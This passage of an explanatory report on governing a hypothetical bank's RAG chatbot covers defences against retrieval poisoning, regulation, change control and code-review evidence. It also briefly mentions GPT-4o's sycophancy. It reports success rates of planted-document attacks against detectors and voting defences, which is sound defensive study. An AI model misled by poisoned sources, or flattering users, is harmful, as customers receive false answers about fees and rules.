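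At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90% of attacks with nearly every model. In a comparison using three models, it took one to nine seconds per question. A more balanced setting detected over 80% and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. At 10,000 conversations a day, that would be about 1,300 false alarms. The rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the right answer. TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement between documents from planted agreement, so the extra correct pages that protect a RAG system against poisoning would also set off the detector. Because it looks for repetition, it could miss a single planted passage. It also needs access to the model's calculations, which the bank doesn't have for a rented model.

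RAGForensics, an older method, starts with an answer that someone already suspects and uses a language model to identify which documents caused it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it detected 85% to 99% of attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. That delay would annoy a customer but would hardly matter to staff investigating a complaint.

### Answering from each passage separately

Another approach is to have the model answer once from each passage and then take a vote. Qian tested this against SilentRetrieval, together with changes to the search:

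| Defence | False answers | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | Normal |
| Re-ranker | 46.8% | 0.12 seconds more |
| Keyword and vector search combined, with re-ranker | 41.5% | 0.12 seconds more |
| Vote over 5 passages | 38.2% | 5 times |
| Vote over 10 passages | 31.4% | 10 times |
| Combined search, re-ranker and vote over 5 | 25.6% | 6 times |
| Combined search, re-ranker and vote over 10 | 21.3% | 11 times |

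One planted passage often won a vote against four others, probably because in many cases the others didn't contain a clear answer. Even the slowest combination let through about one attack in five. Attackers who prepared for the combined search and re-ranker raised their success rate from 41.5% to 44.1%. Qian did not test attackers who prepared for the vote.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that voting can also provide a mathematical guarantee, using a method called RobustRAG. Suppose the search returns ten passages and an attacker controls one. If the other nine produce five votes for £3, one for £2 and three for "I don't know", the attacker's vote can't change the winner. In general, the result is safe if the winner leads by more votes than the number of passages the attacker controls. For free text, RobustRAG counts keywords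 across the separate answers or combines the model's probabilities for each next token.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. But it assumes that only a limited number of the retrieved passages are planted (one in ten in the main tests) and that useful passages outnumber them. With one planted passage allowed, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct response for 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Accuracy without an attack was 53% to 71%. In tests with actual attacks, at most 15% succeeded. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual.

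These percentages apply to sets of 100 questions whose answers are known and whose passages nobody has tampered with. They don't certify the answer to a customer's new question. If only one page states the bank's fee, the correct answer gets only one vote. One false page can then tie with it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, offer a faster method with a different guarantee. Their software forms every group of three from eight retrieved passages, represents each group as a vector, and looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. It then gives the model a weighted average based on the group at the centre. This works if most groups are clean:

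$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

where $K$ is the number of passages, $n$ the size of a group and $\varepsilon$ the number of planted passages. With eight passages and one planted, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two planted, only 20 are, and the condition fails.

In tests on general questions with one older model, the method cut PoisonedRAG's success from 46% to 1%. It took about six seconds per question, compared with 26 to 27 for Tan and colleagues' version of RobustRAG. But the proof only limits how far planted passages can move the average vector, and does not establish that the answer is right. Across six models, the average limit in those tests ranged from 0.93 to 1.74 radians, or about 53 to 100 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees have a similarity of zero, so the guarantee rules out very little, and the case for the method depends on its test results.

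## What regulators and standards ask for

The main US guidance on validating bank models doesn't apply to chatbots, so it doesn't cover their prompts or documents. Rules in some other fields and countries are more relevant. Under most of them, how a change affects a system's purpose or risk matters more than which component changed.

### The US definition of a model

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. SR 26-2 defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theory.

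The invented bank's system prompt and fee schedule don't meet this definition on their own, because neither produces an estimate. They could count only as parts of a larger model, and SR 26-2 gives some support for treating them that way. It lists the quality of inputs among the sources of a model's risk, and it has validators assess the main design choices and the selection of data. Suppose the bank wrote a prompt telling a language model to rate loan applicants from 1 to 100 for their likelihood of default. The rating would be a quantitative estimate, and validators would have good reason to check the prompt as they would check the formula in an ordinary credit model, because both determine how applicants are rated.

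Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes even this case, because it puts generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as answer) outside the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank rated the same applicants with a conventional statistical model, the guidance would apply. Under the footnote, banks' own risk management and governance should still guide them in choosing suitable controls for generative AI.

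The exclusion may not cover every part of a RAG system. SR 26-2 still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and the embedding model and re-ranker don't generate text. They use statistical methods to score how well a passage matches a question. A validator could therefore argue that the search is a model and the retrieval corpus is its input data, even though the language model that receives the passages is exempt. The bank could reply that a similarity score isn't an estimate of anything, or that the search is just one part of a generative system. SR 26-2 doesn't settle the matter. If the validator is right, the guidance covers the bank's documents but not its prompt.

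The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

A bank can also voluntarily apply parts of SR 26-2, some of which suit prompts well. Under SR 26-2, an urgent need can justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. This provision would have allowed OpenAI's emergency prompt edit in April 2025. If a model matters little to the business, the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in how staff use it. SR 26-2 also warns about several models that depend on the same data. If the bank's website assistant and its call-centre software both read the same fee page, one error on that page affects both.

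### Examiners' questions before new guidance

In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2. Such a request imposes no duties, but regulators often use the replies to write new guidance. In May, an article by the law firm Goodwin, *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), treated the plan as a sign that formal guidance was coming. On 9 July, a note by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned. The agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December.

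By June, examiners were nevertheless asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. An examiner could therefore ask the invented bank how it controls its prompt before any regulator has described a good answer.

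Regulators have hinted at what they expect. Goodwin reports that the OCC, in its May 2026 risk report, listed data poisoning and validation among the difficulties with advanced AI and acknowledged that banks' approaches to validation were still evolving. In a speech that month, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision said that managing the risk requires knowing the specific use, and asked whether a bank uses AI for material tasks, how many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers (Federal Reserve, 2026). By the last test, a customer assistant deserves more attention than a drafting tool for staff, even if each of its answers concerns only a few pounds.

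Before the agencies rewrote the guidance, the trade group for retail banks, CBA (2025), told the White House's science office that the principles of model risk management should apply to AI. But it objected that supervisors interpreted those principles inconsistently, which made it harder for banks to adopt the technology. SR 26-2 dealt with the inconsistency by removing generative AI from the guidance, so banks still lack a common standard for it.

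### The dispute among banks

Most banks never validated their AI assistants, even under the old guidance. They classed Microsoft's Copilot and similar software as productivity tools rather than models, which let them give it to staff quickly, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an opinion article in the trade publication Risk.net. At least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, instead validated generative AI by default, including assistants. Four days before SR 26-2 appeared, Xiao (2026) reported in *Model risk in the age of generative AI* that other banks were still hurrying to understand the risks of these multi-purpose tools.

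The label "productivity tool" fits the hypothetical bank's assistant badly, because a customer reads the answer directly and may act on it. The label makes some sense for software that drafts an email for an employee to check.

An AI executive at a large global bank bluntly defended the majority view, telling Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind Copilot. SR 11-7's checks of design and outcomes are reasonable for a model that estimates loan defaults, but they are harder to apply to one that may answer the same question differently each time.

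The more serious part of this objection is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, and that a bank renting one can't inspect its design or training data. Varying answers are less of a problem, because a validator can ask each question several times and estimate how often the answer is wrong.

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argued for the opposite policy in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026. Sharma wants banks to classify both the generative AI system and "the specific applications built upon it" as models, and to validate them formally before deployment. Sharma accepts that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional way, but wants the bank's model risk process to cover their risks, especially false statements and opaque reasoning. Validation would identify weaknesses, which other controls would then address. Sharma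 considers human review of the output the most important of these controls, and also recommends a library of approved and validated prompts.

Sharma says that real-time testing supports the recommendation to classify these systems as models, but the results were not published for confidentiality reasons, so readers cannot check them.

The argument is stronger for applications than for foundation models. If every bank validated the same rented model for all purposes, they would repeat one another's work while knowing less about the model than its vendor does. The invented bank's assistant has a narrower job, so the bank's validators can write questions on 17 subjects, check the answers, and read the whole prompt and the documents behind the most important answers. If a bank can't validate the weights, that is a reason to check the prompt and documents more carefully, since the bank can inspect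 and change both.

Employees who use Copilot can choose from a library of tested and approved prompts, but customers will type whatever they like, so the approach needs some adapting. A system prompt is more suitable for approval because the bank writes it and uses the same text in every conversation. The approval should name the model version, though, because approval for one model is little evidence that the prompt is safe with another. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, the same three sentences made one model's conduct safer and another's less safe.

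Breeden (2025), who runs a model risk firm, proposes something between these positions in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*. Banks would document their prompts and any further training instead of trying to audit a vendor's model. Reviewers could see the prompts and evaluate how edits affected the answers. Independent experts would test the system before launch, especially with hostile and unusual questions, but monitoring after launch would be the main control.

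Breeden is right that a validation offers only a temporary guarantee, but wrong to attribute this to language models continuously learning from new data. The weights of a deployed model normally stay fixed. For the invented bank, the guarantee is temporary because the prompt, the documents, the software and the customers' questions keep changing.

This correction also weakens Breeden's claim that RAG systems suit traditional validation better than general chatbots do. RAG does make validation easier, because a validator can compare each answer with a defined set of approved sources. But the invented bank changes its documents daily, and each change creates a new version of the system that the earlier validation doesn't cover.

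Breeden's monitoring plan is more specific than most. Staff list statements that must be true of any acceptable message. A second language model then checks a sample of the assistant's messages against each statement and sends the doubtful ones to a person. To check facts, it extracts each product term from a message and compares it with the bank's database. Breeden also wants banks to decide in advance which results would make them switch an assistant off, and to keep a replacement ready. If the replacement is a team of human agents, the bank must train them in advance, because otherwise managers will be tempted to leave a faulty assistant running.

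The disagreement about human review is harder to resolve. Sharma treats human checking as the most important control, while Breeden expects people to miss rare errors unless software selects the messages they read. Either way, the hypothetical bank couldn't have a person approve every answer at 10,000 conversations a day.

*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* predicts that regulators will eventually base guidance for generative AI on what banks already do, as they did with SR 11-7. Banks that had abandoned validation would then have to catch up. This gives banks a practical reason to keep records of their prompts and tests now, though it is a guess about regulators' behaviour and doesn't show that validation works.

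### The OCC's framework for examiners

The framework the OCC issued on 4 November 2026 is the closest US regulators have come to describing controls for generative AI in banks. It helps examiners assess how banks use the technology and covers 16 areas, such as data governance and testing, in six groups. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, had a person review and approve it, and expects to update it regularly.

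*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The framework is useful to them because it shows what examiners may ask about.

The framework suggests that a bank document what a system may do, which data it may use and when a person should step in. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a "material change", when it may also reassess the risk. Relevant factors include the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how it affects customers.

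On that basis, deleting the line against investment advice would be a material change, because it alters what the assistant is allowed to do. A routine fee update is harder to classify. It doesn't change the assistant's purpose or permissions, but an error in it could mislead every customer who asks about that fee. The bank would do better to define "material" itself, with examples, than to leave each editor to interpret the word.

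According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, some principles of model risk management may be useful, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation. Reasons to adapt them include the system's possible consequences, how fast it changes, and the bank's reliance on outside models that the vendor keeps updating.

The digital team could argue that nobody can fully validate a prompt that changes every week, so a lighter check is appropriate. A validator could answer that any of 50 edits a year could introduce a fault. Running automated tests on every edit, and independently reviewing only the consequential ones, would address both concerns reasonably well.

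The framework's advice on data governance mentions prompts by name, suggesting that banks consider the data that prompts, outputs, embeddings and logs create, as well as the data the banks supply to the system. That supports keeping a record of what the model read and wrote, but it doesn't call for regression tests of a new system prompt. The advice on privacy covers documents more clearly, because it suggests reviewing again whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes.

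Monitoring of the bank's assistant may cover average performance and also the rare, harmful events that tests before release tend to miss. Using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. If the law requires the bank to give customers accurate information about fees, that duty applies whether a false figure came from the weights, the prompt or an old web page.

### Broader definitions and binding rules

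CRA describes international approaches to the governance of models and AI as increasingly divergent. Five texts from other countries or industries are relevant to changes in prompts and documents: the EU's AI Act, the UK bank supervisor's statement SS1/23, Canada's guideline E-23, the change control plans of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a draft EU text on drug manufacturing called Annex 22. They differ in legal force:

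| Text | Who it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | Binding; most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SS1/23 | UK banks that use their own models to set capital | Supervisory expectations |
| E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions in Canada | Guideline, from May 2027 |
| FDA change control plans | Makers of medical devices that contain AI | Optional, but a maker that relies on a plan must follow it |
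| Annex 22 (2025 draft) | Drug manufacturers | Draft addition to the EU's manufacturing guidelines |

SS1/23 and E-23 define models more broadly than the US agencies do. SS1/23 includes models with qualitative outputs as well as numerical ones. E-23 explicitly includes AI methods and requires only that a model process input data into results. A chatbot that writes prose can meet both definitions, so a UK or Canadian bank would find it harder to argue that its assistant isn't a model. Neither definition mentions system prompts, so the bank has to decide whether editing one counts as changing the model.

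Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition doesn't depend on which component changed, so a prompt edit can be a substantial modification, and retraining may not be one if the provider planned for it.

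The invented bank's assistant would probably not be high-risk, because it answers questions about products. Assessing a person's creditworthiness, however, is on the Act's high-risk list. If the digital team added a line telling the assistant to judge whether a customer was creditworthy enough for a loan, that line could change the system's legal status more than a new set of weights would, by giving it a high-risk purpose. The Act would then treat the bank as the system's provider and give it much heavier duties.

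The Act also covers documents to some extent. It defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, which fits retrieved passages well. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank that uses a lending assistant would therefore have a reason to check its own policy documents, though the duty would be weaker for pages that an outside publisher controls.

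EU rules for general-purpose models focus much more on weights. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a prompt uses no training compute, so it can never meet that threshold, however much it changes the model's answers. The threshold would therefore be a poor way to decide which changes to test, though it is a reasonable way to decide who must document a model's training.

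### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has the most practical approach to frequent edits. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes by following the plan, without a new application, but any change outside the plan may need one.

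The invented bank could do the same with its prompt and documents. An independent reviewer might approve this plan once a year:

| Change | Approval | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New wording for greetings and tone | In advance | The full regression suite shows no fall beyond an agreed limit |
| A fee update from the bank's central database | In advance | Software confirms the amount on every affected page |
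| A new booklet from the travel insurer | In advance, unless amounts or telephone numbers change | Staff check the affected answers |
| Any change to the rules on investment advice or complaints | Separate independent review | The reviewer sees test results with the old and new wording |
| A new purpose, such as assessing borrowers | Full validation and legal review | The assistant can't start the new task until both are complete |

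This plan would spare the bank a separate review of every routine edit. It would also make the independent reviewer's work more useful, because the reviewer would set limits and test conditions instead of checking minor wording such as greetings. The plan's weak point is sorting the edits, since those that seem harmless, such as changes to tone, can be risky. xAI blamed instructions about tone for some of Grok's worst replies. The bank should therefore run the full test suite even on pre-approved changes, and send any surprising result to the reviewer.

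The 2025 draft of Annex 22 is far more restrictive and rules out generative AI for critical manufacturing tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For those tasks, it accepts only models that don't learn during use and that always give the same output for the same input. A bank could hardly hold a chatbot to that standard, but it could easily adopt the draft's rule on changes. When anyone changes the model, the system around it or the process it serves, the manufacturer must document the change, decide whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to.

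For the bank, this could mean recording one sentence for a corrected spelling mistake and a longer explanation for a new rule. That is much less work than validating every edit. It would also give later editors the explanations that Tafreshipour and colleagues found missing from most prompt changes in open-source projects.

### What the vendor's audit may leave out

For the models it covers, SR 26-2 says that banks should validate vendor products, including data and complete models, and keep monitoring them even when the vendor withholds the code. It wouldn't support a bank skipping some of this work because the model's developer had been audited.

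Developers' own controls may become stronger soon. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six US companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is unclear whether auditors will examine the system prompts of the companies' own products, such as ChatGPT. In any case, the developer's auditors would have little reason to examine a prompt that the bank wrote or a fee page that its marketing staff changed afterwards.

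## Evidence on independent review

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether independent review makes system prompts or retrieval corpora more reliable. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where surveys have found no sign that approval by an outside board reduces failures. Research on code review is only slightly more encouraging, because most defects that reviewers find affect how easy the code is to maintain, not whether it works.

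### What different reviewers can catch

At the hypothetical bank, a member of the digital team could read a colleague's edit before it goes live. A separate validation team with its own managers could test the edit. The bank could also pay an outside firm to assess the assistant from time to time, or publish the prompt for anyone to inspect.

| Reviewer | Mistakes | Unauthorised changes | Conflicts of interest | Hidden instructions |
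|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Contradictions, wrong amounts, unclear wording | Yes, if software blocks unapproved edits | Rarely, since the colleague has the same targets | Only with the full text that reaches the model |
| Validation team | Also faults that appear only in tests | Yes, by comparing the live version with the approved one | Often | Yes, with access to the logs |
| Outside assessor | Similar, but only at intervals | Past ones, from the records | Including those of senior managers | Yes, if the contract gives access to the logs |
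| The public | Whatever outsiders recognise as wrong | Only after release | Sometimes | Rarely, since the published text may omit them |

Suppose the bank judges the digital team by how few conversations it passes to human staff, and someone adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to try two answers before offering to transfer the customer. A colleague with the same target may see this as a sensible saving, while a validator is more likely to ask what happens to a customer whose card has just been stolen. An outside assessor can also question the target, but the bank pays the assessor's fee, which creates another conflict of interest.

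Reviewers cannot stop an unauthorised edit if the software will release it without approval. In May 2025, an xAI employee got around the company's review process. Outsiders can review only what the operator chooses to publish, which may be a small part of what the model reads.

### The missing trial

A limited search of recent research papers found no direct trial of independent review for prompt edits, though companies may have run some privately. Such a trial would send a random half of an organisation's prompt edits to an independent reviewer, release the other half after a colleague's approval, and count the faults that reached users from each half.

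One reason may be the number of edits a trial would need. If 2% of edits cause trouble and independent review halves that, a trial would need about 1,800 edits in each group, according to the formula for unpaired tests. The bank makes 50 edits a year, so its trial would last 73 years.

The most closely related studies examine answers or documents. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which a judge model sends risky or uncertain answers to human reviewers. Staff record each failure with its prompt version, repair the prompt, and repeat the tests before closing the case. This would suit the bank well, but the researchers haven't finished their before-and-after comparison and don't claim that the procedure works.

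In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026), a model from one company reviewed the work of a coding agent built on another company's model and found significant problems in 8 of 20 turns. The true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64% because the sample was so small. The researchers had also selected the tasks. They discovered that their software could count a review as successful when the reviewer had received only part of the material. A bank would make a similar mistake if it showed a reviewer only one changed line of a prompt.

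*Mind the Gap: A Deployed Multi-Agent System for Documentation Maintenance* (2026; unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's similarly named paper) describes a system in which AI drafts corrections to a technical service's help pages. A person must review every change, because a wrong correction would become the authoritative answer for many users. The researchers didn't measure how long the reviews took, so they can't say whether the system saves effort overall.

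### Approval boards in ordinary software

Many companies send significant software changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote them. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveyed almost 1,000 people about such practices for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. It sorted respondents into four performance groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes failed. Those who needed approval from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but it found that additional approvals were associated with larger, less frequent and riskier releases.

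DORA concludes that organisations should move away from external approval, but its survey does not establish this. Two of the four performance measures are about speed, and waiting for approval takes time, so some of the link between external approval and poor performance comes from the measures themselves. Only 12% of respondents, or about 120 people, were in the lowest group. The same people reported both their approval process and their results. A company with unreliable software may also have created an approval board because of its failures. Large companies performed worse than small ones, which DORA attributes to tightly coupled systems as well as heavy procedures.

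The result on failure rates is more useful because speed doesn't directly affect it. One sentence in the 2019 edition seems to say that earlier research found fewer failures with heavy approval, but this is probably a slip. The researchers' 2018 book, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, found "no correlation with change fail rate". Separate research by Forrester, reported in *The New Change Management*, also found no correlation between sending every change to a board and failure rates. But boards may receive more difficult changes, which would hide some of their benefit.

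In a later edition of the survey, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023), teams with faster code reviews had 50% better software delivery performance, though DORA's measure of performance again includes speed. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that AI helps teams deliver more software but often reduces stability. RedMonk (2025) quotes the survey's finding that AI adoption is "associated with increasing instability". If the bank's digital team used AI to draft more prompt edits, its reviewers would have more to read and perhaps more faults to find.

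The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) drew on records as well as questionnaires, and analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency ones. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that some boards rejected no changes that year. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as rubber-stamping.

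A high approval rate is weak evidence that a board is useless, because staff may prepare a change more carefully when they know somebody will examine it. A board can also get a change corrected without rejecting it, so the number of changes altered because of review would be a better measure. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports proportionally fewer incidents both at firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old and at firms that released changes often. Formal oversight and frequent small changes therefore seem compatible, although these findings are correlations.

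### What code review finds

Code review, in which another developer reads a change before it is added to the main program, resembles a colleague's review of a prompt edit. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 proposed changes in 182 open-source projects. Files that received more review comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. This may be because reviewers comment more on difficult files, which would need more fixes anyway.

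*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated an influential analysis of Qt, a software toolkit, and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. It examined measures such as the number of reviewers, the length of discussion and how rushed the review was. The apparent effect of these measures depended heavily on which other variables were in the model, and models without the review measures predicted defects just as well or better. A component's size, authorship and past defects were more informative.

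These studies can't show what would happen without any review. Chrome's developers must review every change, so the comparison is between more and less intensive review. Reviewers also notice many faults that developers then fix before release, and those faults are never counted.

The kinds of problems reviewers notice are a better reason for caution. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the defects found in review made code harder to maintain but didn't stop it from working. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments concern security. Prompt reviewers may likewise notice clumsy sentences more readily than dangerous ones.

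Reviewers also get tired. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. In their own data, each additional file in a change lowered a given file's odds of receiving any comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files would lower those odds by about 60% ($0.913^{10} \approx 0.40$). If the bank asks somebody to read every page that changed overnight, the riskiest pages should come first.

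### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers with an update that it treated as content. Its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks, receives two kinds of update. The first is new versions of the sensor's code, which include its AI models. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on these, then releases them to its own staff and early adopters. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is "Rapid Response Content", which describes new attack patterns. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), this content had no staged release. CrowdStrike stresses that it is configuration data, not code.

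CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February 2024. A definition file listed 21 inputs for a new type of content, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first few content updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, an update required a specific value for that input. An automated validator approved the update on the assumption that all 21 inputs existed. The sensor then tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

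CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. About 99% of the sensors were back online after ten days. CrowdStrike had stress-tested one example of the new content type in March, and partly relied on that result and on earlier successful updates when it released the July update. It now tests every such update, releases each one in stages and gives customers more control over the timing. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its quality process.

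The outage is a strong argument for testing content as seriously as code, but a weaker one for independent approval. The mismatch was in the code, which had passed the heavier checks. A reviewer comparing the July update with the definition file would have found nothing wrong, but installing the update on one Windows test machine would probably have exposed the fault.

The comparison with prompts and documents also has limits. The sensor would crash whenever it tried to read the missing input, so one good test could reveal the fault, but a bad line in a prompt may cause trouble in only one conversation in a hundred. Software can count inputs exactly, but it can't prove that a sentence about refunds will have its intended effect. The sensor also runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, where an error can disable the whole computer. A bank can restore its old prompt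 in time for the next conversation, but it may have more trouble noticing the fault because a wrong refund rule doesn't cause a visible crash.

### What independence adds

People tend to test their work under the assumptions they made when they wrote it. CrowdStrike's definition file and validator both assumed 21 inputs, and its tests never checked this assumption. Someone at a bank who writes "refund the fee within 30 days" knows when the 30 days begin, and may test the line only with questions that make this clear. Another employee could share the assumption. The bank would do better to have somebody write test questions from the refund policy without seeing the new line. A colleague can do this, so the bank doesn't always need a separate department.

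The number of people affected is another reason for independent review. An employee who misunderstands a rule misleads only the customers they serve, but a prompt edit can affect all 10,000 of the assistant's daily conversations. Releasing the edit to 5% of customers first reduces that to 500 a day without anyone else's approval. This guards well against obvious faults, but less well against those that customers discover on next month's statement.

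Insiders can also abuse their access. DORA accepts that nobody should control a change from start to finish, and argues that a colleague's approval, recorded by the software, is enough. That should stop an employee who acts alone, but it offers less protection when the whole team benefits from the edit or a manager wants it approved. Independent review is therefore most valuable for lines on refunds, complaints and sales, where the bank's interests can conflict with the customer's.

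### What independence costs

Delay is harmful when the waiting edit would correct an error. If every affected customer counts equally, a review prevents more harm than it causes when

$$p\,c\,H\,T > B\,d$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the edit contains a fault, and $c$ is the chance that the reviewer catches it. The fault would affect $H$ customers a day for $T$ days. The edit would help $B$ customers a day, and the review takes $d$ days.

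Suppose 2% of edits are faulty, reviewers catch half the faults, and each fault would mislead 100 customers a day for ten days. A review then protects ten customers on average. If the edit corrects an answer that misleads five customers a day, a two-day review delays the correction and leaves ten more customers misled, which cancels that benefit. This is a good argument for matching the review to the risk. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for more scrutiny.

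A more basic objection is that reviewers can't predict a model's behaviour from text. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions and were right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy by only two percentage points. An editor's persuasive note about a change could likewise make a reviewer more confident but barely more accurate, although the experiment didn't involve system prompts.

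Prompt instructions that look sensible can also hurt performance. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that adding phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with lower scores on maths problems. Most of the effect came from one of the two datasets, so the finding doesn't establish a general rule.

The objection applies to reviewers who read only the edit. The bank could also give reviewers the old and new answers to the same questions, with the differences marked. *What's the Difference?* (2025) develops a method for this that uses word patterns in the outputs to help people identify the effects of a prompt change.

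Using a model as the reviewer would save time but could produce many false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short programs. Under the more favourable of two sets of labels, about 35% of the rejections would be of correct code if 10% of programs were faulty. If only 2% were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, the share would be about 74%. A model's warning therefore justifies having a person check an edit, but not blocking the edit automatically.

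Emergencies, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, call for an exception. The FCA's low failure rate for emergency changes is mildly reassuring, but an incident is often already open when staff make such a change, so a fault it causes may not be counted as a new incident. The bank could let two people release an emergency edit immediately and have an independent reviewer examine it by the next working day. Restoring a complete version that reviewers had already approved would need no second approval. DORA aims to make the normal process fast enough for emergencies too, which is realistic for automated tests but harder for a small validation team.

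Approval can also become a formality, as the FCA's figures suggest. The bank could check for this by occasionally giving reviewers an edit with a known fault, in a copy of the system that can't reach customers. If they caught 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from 36% to 81%. That estimate is imprecise, but more useful than a 90% approval rate.

### Three changes at the bank

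If a member of the digital team corrects "withdrawl" to "withdrawal" in the prompt, a colleague can approve the edit in a minute while software runs the regression tests. An independent reviewer would add almost nothing. But the author shouldn't decide whether an edit only fixes a typo, because a single keystroke can also change £30 to £300. Software can send any edit that changes a number, or a word such as "not", for closer review.

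The next change is a new refund rule that lets the assistant promise to refund the cash withdrawal fee if a customer complains within 30 days. This change deserves independent review before release. The validation team should write questions from the approved policy, including complaints on day 30 and day 31 and cases where the withdrawal and the statement have different dates. It should also check that the assistant still tells customers about their right to complain after a refusal. A staged release could give two customers with the same complaint different promises, so the bank could instead test the new version on old refund questions, then release it to everyone on the day the policy starts. It should also publish the policy so that customers can compare it with what the assistant told them. If the rule causes errors, staff can immediately direct all refund questions to a person and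 review that edit afterwards.

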